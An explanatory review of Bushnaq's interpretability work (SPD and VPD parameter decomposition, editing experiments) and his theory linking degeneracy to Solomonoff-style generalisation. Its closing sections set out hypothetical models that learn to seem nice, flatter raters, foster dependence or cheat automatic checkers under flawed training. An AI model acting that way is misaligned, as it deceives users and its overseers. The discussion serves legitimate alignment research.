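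SPD avoided APD's problem of producing components that were too short, and it handled slightly larger and more complex toy models than APD could. For one of these models, the team took a network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions and inserted a 2-by-2 identity matrix in the middle. SPD split the matrix into two subcomponents that are active on every input and add up to the identity. A dictionary of activation directions would probably have described the same matrix as five separate copying rules.

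Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They worked independently but thank Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey for frequent debate. SPD's original importance networks process one position at a time, so they may have to treat both uses of "bank" alike in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to fix this. They then decomposed a two-layer toy model that finds an earlier copy of a token and repeats whatever followed it. SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit, with one subcomponent in each matrix except the last value matrix, which had 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

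They also decomposed GPT2-small on two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. For each athlete, suppressing one or two rank-one directions in the first MLP (fully connected) layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on unrelated examples. However, a decomposition fitted to two sentences explains very little of the model, and nobody had yet tested SPD with worst-case ablations rather than random ones.

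### Testing the worst combination

Suppose two subcomponents add +3 and −3 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so both can be discarded under a test that removes all the unimportant parts together. Removing just one shifts the output by 3, so an explanation that leaves out the pair will fail when someone edits one of them.

Testing every combination also rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a component for each training input that produces exactly the right output and counts as important only on that input. It would reconstruct the model perfectly without explaining how the model works, but it fails the test when the components for other inputs may also be switched on. When a decomposition passes, explanations of single inputs can be combined, because adding the parts that matter for one input doesn't disrupt the output on another.

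Random masks test the +3 and −3 pair only weakly. With both importances at zero, the typical error is about 1.2. Across 100 such pairs, the random errors partly cancel, so the typical total is about 12. The worst masks keep every +3 and delete every −3, which gives an error of 300.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe the next method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. VPD keeps the random masks and adds a second set, chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. They found that without this step, worst-case masks could make the network's output worse than random.

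Giving the attacker complete freedom would make the test too strict. In the circuits-in-superposition construction, idle circuits leak small errors that mostly cancel, and an attacker could keep all the positive errors and delete the negative ones. When evaluating a decomposition, the team therefore makes the attacker use the same settings for a whole batch of text, so it has to find systematic flaws rather than exploit the noise in one input.

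VPD also penalises subcomponents that are frequently important. Two unrelated mechanisms can share one rank-one matrix, and the team saw signs of this, with some subcomponents serving one function when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The basic penalty on importances doesn't favour separating such mechanisms. The new term multiplies a subcomponent's total importance by the logarithm of one plus that total. A subcomponent that is fully important on 1,000 tokens incurs a penalty of about 9,970, compared with about 8,970 in total for two that are each fully important on 500 tokens.

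A single transformer now predicts all the importances, using activations from every layer and position. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as in the language model the team decomposed.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

That model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the team trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text. They split 24 matrices, all except the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 ended up in use, and about 205 are active per token position.

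How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which of them stay on:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

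The last column shows what percentage of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss. The 11.8% means that the active subcomponents alone predict text about as well as the model did after 11,800 of its 100,000 training steps. This figure is the fairest test of the claim that about 205 subcomponents account for each prediction, because random masks leave many of the other subcomponents partly on.

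Bushnaq had earlier argued for this measure when he criticised SAEs. SAE papers often report how much of the loss an SAE recovers compared with deleting a layer's activations. If the original loss is 2, deletion raises it to 13 and the SAE gives 3, the SAE recovers about 91%. But reducing the loss from 3 to 2 may take most of a model's training compute. He guessed that most SAEs recover 1 to 10% of that compute, or less. The highest figure he knew of was 10%, for an SAE with 16 million entries in one layer of GPT-4.

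VPD's 8 to 27% looks good next to that, especially as it replaces all 24 matrices at once, but the models are hard to compare. The small model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, nearly 800 per parameter, and by the end its loss was falling so slowly that even a 0.01 rise is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute.

The decomposition is much less robust to deliberate attack. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent on the masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents moves the predictions further from the original than uniform guessing would. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect much greater robustness is achievable, but they do not know how much is enough. They suggest starting from the ablations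 researchers would realistically want to perform.

VPD also doesn't find the same subcomponents each time. When the team repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions, and only 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices. The team suggests that degeneracy may be the reason, and that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. That could well be right, but it is awkward for a line of work that began by trying to remove arbitrary choices from the description of a network.

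### Comparison with transcoders

A *transcoder* is a wide, sparse layer trained to imitate an MLP layer. Cross-layer transcoders also write to later layers. The team replaced all four MLP layers at once with each method's reconstruction. At a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, whether the team measured sparsity by active pieces per matrix, active pieces per layer or active parameters.

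This comparison favours VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to copy each layer separately. When the team trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's clear lead disappeared. Per-layer transcoders with 16 active units raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

The transcoders achieved this only under the conditions they had trained in. A transcoder can receive either the original activations or activations distorted by earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received distorted ones, and those trained on distorted activations raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when they received the originals. With VPD, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which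 helps prediction but makes them a misleading account of what each layer computes.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the team gave it between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, it always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them (counted differently from the figure above). The transcoders used nearly all their available units. A second test, which matched units between smaller and larger dictionaries, is less convincing because VPD's subcomponents rarely match across runs at all. In that test, 57% of units in the smaller per-layer transcoder had several matches in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

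To measure how coherent the pieces are, the team used an intruder test. A language model sees several passages that activate a piece and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders once the team ignored importances below 0.1.

Unlike transcoders, VPD also works on attention layers without modification. In the second layer, it found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that together make the model attend to recent tokens, particularly the previous one. They do this across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would show only part of the mechanism.

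### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and searched for a small set that preserves this one prediction, even under adversarial masks. The search kept 150 subcomponents. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each one directly affects the others, and followed the strongest connections back from the output.

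One path begins at "princess", where subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to the word. The last attention layer then carries what appears to be a signal for "female" to "lost". Deleting the subcomponent that writes this signal changes the model's top prediction to "his". The query and key subcomponents involved are active almost everywhere, so the attention isn't specific to gender. A second path begins at "lost", where MLP subcomponents detect a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

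Without adversarial masks, the search keeps only six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to these two paths. They give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model does. Under adversarial masks, the probability falls below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the set of 150, because the six can produce "her" but do not suppress the paths that lead to other words. The authors think that a large part of the existing research on finding circuits by masking mistakes sets like these six for the mechanism and treats the rest of the model as interference.

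The team repeated the analysis on "The prince lost" and found six subcomponents that were less specific to gender. When the team ran the princess sentence through them, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore default to male pronouns unless there is evidence of a female subject.

This is still far from a full explanation. The authors did not try to understand all 150 subcomponents. Their graph records how strongly the parts influence each other but not what each one computes, so nobody could calculate the model's prediction from the graph alone.

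### Emoticons and German

If subcomponents are real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. The team found several subcomponents in the third MLP layer that are active almost exclusively on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the write direction of one subcomponent with a direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edit required no training, and the edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

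They compared the manual edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights. LoRAs trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but they disturbed unrelated text more. LoRAs trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the edit did. The authors call their example cherry-picked, and Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also acknowledges a performance gap.

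In June 2026 Bushnaq tried a method between manual editing and fine-tuning, as a hackathon project at Goodfire. He used gradient descent to change only the multipliers on existing subcomponents of the same 67M-parameter model. He wanted to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its ability to predict English.

He began with 16 subcomponents, but most had automatically generated labels that referred to foreign languages in general. Keeping only the one labelled as purely German worked better and left a single multiplier to train. Training on about 4 German tokens made this multiplier negative and raised the loss on German to about 10.8, the same as guessing uniformly, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1. The LoRA baselines, which added matrices throughout the model, needed 32 German tokens to do the same.

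Bushnaq had accidentally told the AI agent running the experiment to protect only English, so the training objective did not protect other languages. The LoRAs often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The single multiplier left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian. Bushnaq had the subcomponent's activating examples checked and found that it did not activate only on German.

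As Bushnaq pointed out, comparing 4 tokens with 32 overstates the method's advantage, because the decomposition and its labels had already used a lot of German text. Some of the advantage might also come from knowing which matrix to change. He tested this with a LoRA confined to the same matrix. It needed less German text than the other LoRAs but more than the single multiplier, and it still made the model much worse at the other languages.

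A commenter asked whether an SAE could have done the same, since its training data would also have included plenty of German. Bushnaq replied that this would be hard to test. SAE directions describe activations, so they do not specify a change to the weights. One could fix one side of a LoRA to an SAE direction, but that would leave the other side unconstrained. One could subtract a "German" direction from the activations, but subtracting a constant would affect English text too. He added that he had never tried steering a model this way. A closer comparison would subtract the direction only when the SAE's German feature is active. Until someone tries that, the experiment is evidence that VPD's pieces are useful for editing, but not that they are better than an SAE's.

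### Larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai tested VPD on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, VPD's subcomponents scored 0.20 on an intruder test, which is exactly chance. Their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), scored 0.62. VPD's subcomponents were also more redundant, with an average overlap of 0.44 between the sets of tokens that activate them, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

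They blame VPD's reliance on the final output, since in a deep model the training signal has to pass back through many layers. ASPD learns a set of sparse activation features, much as an SAE does, and ties each piece of the matrix to one feature. It then trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output. Adding this local target to VPD improved its results, but they remained worse than ASPD's.

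This is a serious warning about scaling, even allowing that it comes from the developers of a rival method and that VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. But ASPD gives up much of what VPD is meant to guarantee. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights and survive arbitrary ablations, but left them out after finding mixed or negative effects. Without those requirements, the pieces could reproduce a matrix's output without matching how the matrix works, as in the eight-direction trick.

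## Simplicity, generalisation and alignment, December 2024 to August 2026

Bushnaq came to think that degeneracy, which makes a network hard to decompose, also explains why networks generalise. For any set of training data, countless functions fit the data but get new cases wrong, yet trained networks tend to get new cases right. Bushnaq has described rewatching an introductory video on deep learning to look for the step that makes this happen, and never finding it.

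### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is an idealised solution to this problem from algorithmic information theory (AIT). It treats every program that a universal computer can run as a hypothesis about the data, and gives a program p of |p| bits a starting weight of 2^(−|p|). The probability of a string x before any evidence is therefore

P(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that output x

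A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well, and the next prediction is a weighted average of the programs' predictions. The total error, in bits, exceeds the unavoidable error from randomness by at most the length of the shortest program that generates the data, called the *Kolmogorov complexity*. The full method is uncomputable, but Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers now regularly cite it as a possible part of the explanation of deep learning.

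The preference for short programs can arise without being built in, because simple computations can be written in more ways. Suppose every program of exactly 20 bits gets equal weight, on a computer that ignores anything after the end of a program. If a computation needs only 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so at least 1 in 32 of the programs perform it. If a computation needs 15 bits, as few as 1 in 32,768 may perform it.

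*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* (Bushnaq, Hänni and Vaintrob, 2024) discusses some slides by Bushnaq and considers whether neural networks work like Solomonoff induction. Bushnaq proposes that weights play the role of program code and degenerate weights the role of padding. On this view, simple functions occupy exponentially more of parameter space than complicated ones, and gradient descent is a "bargain bin" approximation of Solomonoff induction.

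### A bound for neural networks

In *Proof idea* (February 2025), Bushnaq outlined how to prove this. He would first limit the programs' length, running time and memory. The limited method should still predict about as well as any program within those limits, apart from a penalty equal to that program's length. This is useful only if some efficient program predicts the data acceptably, which he thinks is true of much of the real world. The last step would be to show that a transformer that feeds its outputs back in as inputs amounts to a computer with such limits.

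Seven months later, Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proved a bound that does not need the last step. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all weight settings in a large box. It receives inputs one at a time, predicts a yes-or-no label for each, and updates by Bayes' rule when it sees the label. After N examples, for any weight setting w* in the box and any tolerance ε ≥ 0,

expected error of the learner ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + expected error of w*

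Both errors are totals over the N examples. The error on one example is the cross-entropy, which averages −log₂ of the probability given to each label according to how likely that label is. The setting w* is a reference network, and C is the cost in bits of locating it:

C(w*, ε) = −log₂ (volume of settings that behave like w* / volume of the box)

A setting behaves like w* if its log₂-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε for every possible input and label. If 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings behave like w*, C is 1,000 bits. With ε = 0.001 and a million examples, the learner's total error is at most 2,000 bits above that of w*, or 0.002 bits per example.

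The proof is short:

1. The learner's total error on a sequence of labels is −log₂ of the average probability that the weight settings in the box give to the whole sequence.
2. Ignoring every setting that does not behave like w* can only lower this average, so it can only raise the error.
3. Each remaining setting gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it, or 2^(−Nε) times over the whole sequence.
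4. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C) · 2^(−Nε) times the probability from w*. Taking −log₂, and then the expectation over the labels, gives the three terms of the bound.

No step depends on where the inputs come from. Standard SLT assumes that they are independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't readily apply to a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors. The new bound covers this case if w* also works indoors. However, it limits only the total error, so the learner could incur all 2,000 extra bits on the first indoor pictures. The learner also sees the correct label after every prediction, unlike a deployed network with frozen weights.

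The bound also treats degeneracy more strictly than the learning coefficient, which depends on average behaviour over the training distribution. C requires a match on every possible input, so weights that are free only because the training data never exercise them do not count as free. Bushnaq first wrote that an out-of-distribution version of the learning coefficient would tend to be smaller than the usual one. A later wording of *From SLT to AIT* corrects this to as large or larger. It is still unknown how much larger it is and whether anyone can estimate it for a real network.

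### Is a large region a short program?

The bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so it cannot by itself explain why neural networks generalise well. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that SLT does not explain generalisation at all. A preference for functions that fill large regions of parameter space helps only if those functions describe the world.

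Bushnaq's answer would be a proof that large regions correspond to short programs, and he split the problem into two conjectures. The first is that induction over programs does about as well as Bayesian learning on any network, apart from the overhead of describing the network's architecture. He guesses that something like this is true. The second matters more for a theory of deep learning. It is that Bayesian learning on a network does about as well as any short program, apart from the overhead of building a computer inside the network. He expects this to fail for many architectures, such as polynomials, and could not prove it for transformers.

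The difficulty is in the padding. If one neuron stores each bit of the program, a short program leaves spare neurons. Large negative biases can switch these off, and the neurons' other weights can then take almost any value. This is not enough, because the biases still have to stay negative and very large weights could switch the neurons on again. In the version he described in February 2025, storing one bit of program took about 2.5 parameters for each dimension of the residual stream. For a stream of width 1,000 and 16-bit parameters, each bit of program would add about 40,000 bits to the bound. He called this construction "stupidly inefficient" and hoped to improve it, but in the comments on *From SLT to AIT* he was still getting an unwanted factor. He had not tried recurrent networks.

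A commenter who works on SLT doubted that program length and the learning coefficient were automatically connected. The commenter argued that program length usually enters Solomonoff induction through the choice of prior. With continuous weights, the prior affects only a constant term in the error, while the learning coefficient multiplies log n, where n is the number of examples, and so matters more as data accumulate. Bushnaq replied that a uniform prior over weights already favours shorter programs, because if some layers simulate a computer and others store its program, a shorter program leaves more weights free. They eventually largely agreed that program length, with suitable factors and an allowance for the simulated computer, would give an upper bound on the learning coefficient. Bushnaq accepted that it was misleading to describe the two as "sort of" the same, because a transformer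 may have a simpler way to make a prediction than simulating a computer.

Another critic of such comparisons objected that deep learning does not search over programs of different lengths, because a network's size and running time are fixed. The padding argument answers the point about length. The point about running time is harder to dismiss, and Bushnaq himself expects the learning coefficient of a network without feedback to reflect the size of a circuit rather than the length of a program.

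### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

Even if proved, the second conjecture would apply to a learner that considers every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent improves one setting in small steps. Hänni and Vaintrob both thought this difference was fundamental, and Vaintrob argued that whether gradient descent can find a solution matters even more than the solution's volume.

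Their main example was parity. Suppose there are 50 switches, and the label is 1 when an odd number of the switches in some hidden subset are on. Fifty bits are enough to specify the subset, so the rule is a short program, and linear algebra can find it from a little more than 50 random examples. Gradient descent struggles to find the rule because a guess that is wrong about even one switch predicts no better than chance, so there is no partial success to improve on.

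Bushnaq agreed that his slides were simplified and that Bayesian learning can do some things that gradient descent can't. But he thought that local steps could add up to a search that is not local, because what a learner already knows affects what it tries to fit next. Someone who cannot design a car might first design one for an imaginary world where wheels turn without engines, then use that design as a starting point for the real problem.

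It is also unclear whether Bayesian learning on networks generalises as well as the theory requires. A closing comment on *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, apparently by Hänni, suggests that Bayesian learning on infinitely wide networks behaves more like fitting a polynomial, though the commenter was not sure of the calculation. Bushnaq has disputed a 2021 experiment by Pavel Izmailov and colleagues, in which approximately Bayesian networks generalised worse than ordinary ones in some tests. The sampling runs produced mostly the same predictions but different values for some of the weights, so he suspects that they spent too little time in the large regions where simple solutions lie. His criticism is reasonable, but it leaves the theory without a direct test.

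### Why alignment might generalise worse

In August 2026 Bushnaq argued that even if training favours simple functions, it does not follow that a model's good behaviour in training will carry over to other situations as its capabilities do. He did not claim that the argument was original. The alignment researcher Nate Soares had already warned, in *A central AI alignment problem*, that capabilities may generalise where alignment does not.

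Bushnaq's first argument is that general capability lowers almost any training loss, while real alignment often doesn't. Training environments contain bugs, wrong labels and strategies that their designers never considered. A model still learns something if engineers load Spanish Wikipedia by mistake instead of weather records, and even cheating a good automatic checker takes skill. But a model with something like human empathy might spend part of its time on ten million calculus problems wondering whether this is the best thing it could be doing. A model with stranger goals and no such distractions would score slightly better. Human raters may likewise reward agreeableness over sincerity. The problem therefore arises within the training distribution, because the trainers don't know what aligned behaviour would look like and reward something else.

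The Bayesian picture suggests that a slightly better fit to the training data can favour a misaligned objective over the aligned one. If the misaligned objective saves 0.001 bits per example, it gains 1,000 bits over a million examples, so it is favoured unless it takes at least 1,000 more bits to specify. More data increases this advantage if the same error appears throughout the data.

His second argument is that a capable agent tends to correct its mistakes but not its values. Suppose a model has learned to calculate logarithms but has also picked up a bias towards answers that start with a 2. It might give the base-10 logarithm of 50 as 2.70 instead of 1.70. The model can discover the error by raising 10 to the power of 2.70, which gives about 500. If it uses the number to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the results will also be wrong. Because the model is trying to get the simulation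 right, it has a reason to find and override the bias.

Suppose the model's trainers wanted it to value being nice, but the raters sometimes rewarded sycophancy, so it learned to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may well notice that it has these values, but it won't discover from a failed calculation that they are an error. Whether it changes them depends on what it already values. It might drop the sycophancy, drop the niceness, or combine them into something new. A desire to have the values its trainers intended would help, but the trainers would first have to instil that desire accurately.

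Bushnaq compares this with human evolution. Adrenaline helps people escape tigers but hinders them in maths tests, so they try to stay calm when taking one. Sex evolved because it led to reproduction, but people who use condoms feel no need to correct the mismatch.

### Objections

Bushnaq had earlier made much the same case in a comment. One person pointed out in reply that language models probably already have a decent representation of human values. This person agreed that goals do not converge as capabilities do, but thought that learning from fewer examples would help, because people could check each example more carefully. This would reduce the errors described in Bushnaq's first argument, though only those that people can recognise. Someone else in the discussion warned that anyone who rejected every plan that relies on generalisation would also have predicted that neural networks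 don't work. That is a good reason to measure how alignment generalises instead of deciding in advance.

The best evidence for the opposing view comes from fine-tuning. A language model needs billions of tokens to become competent, but then perhaps only thousands of pieces of human feedback to become much better at following instructions. If alignment can build on what a model already understands, it may generalise along with that understanding. Developers can also use capable models to help with oversight, inspect a model's internals, and test it in simulated situations. These are real advantages, but we would also expect a model that had learned to please its raters to behave well after fine-tuning.

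A commenter on *Will capabilities generalise more* says the relevant feedback is whatever people look at to judge how well an AI is doing. On this view, values have an outside reference, at least while people can see problems and correct them. Bushnaq's second argument allows for this, since it concerns what happens when supervision misses something or ends. The argument is strongest for agents that nobody can supervise well, and much weaker for a system that developers keep testing and retraining. It also gives no reason to think that a small error in values must grow.

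The comparison with evolution is the weakest part of the case. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution could shape human learning only indirectly, through the genome, whereas developers train the whole system directly. Bushnaq's two arguments don't depend on the comparison, but without it they rest mostly on invented examples.

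### What interpretability is for

In a short 2025 post, Bushnaq explained why he works on interpretability. He wants a science of intelligence, which he considers a prerequisite for most of the research needed to align a superintelligence. He compares himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla, who needs to understand the combustion engine before a list of every plate and cable would be useful. For language models, the equivalent of understanding the engine would be a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write himself instead of training it. A commenter doubted that language models have such a simple core.

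He hopes this science will help with both specifying a goal and giving an AI that goal. Nobody can define "strawberry" or "don't destroy the world" mathematically, but GPT-4 evidently has some working concept of a strawberry, and understanding that concept might show what a definition would look like. As for giving an AI a goal, he doesn't expect to find neat "goal circuits" in a model like Anthropic's Claude 3.7, because goals probably emerge over many steps of computation, and researchers first have to understand single steps. This is more cautious than the 2022 hope that an agent's goals might form a separate module. In the shorter term, he thinks interpretability could help detect deception and settle arguments about what current alignment methods do inside a model.

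Bushnaq does not mention interpretability in his August 2026 argument. Nor does he explain there how anyone would tell a wish to be nice from a wish to seem nice in a network's weights, or how to correct the wish to seem nice without an outside standard for values. A commenter on the 2025 post raised the related problem that even a good understanding of the circuitry behind an AI's values would not automatically show what those values lead to in very different circumstances.

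Bushnaq also thought that the field had made little progress compared with the size of the task and would probably run out of time, so humanity should try to gain more. He cited LIGO, the gravitational-wave detector, as evidence that people can get complicated things right on the first critical try. A commenter pointed out that the original LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing, and its builders used what they learned to make the version that worked.
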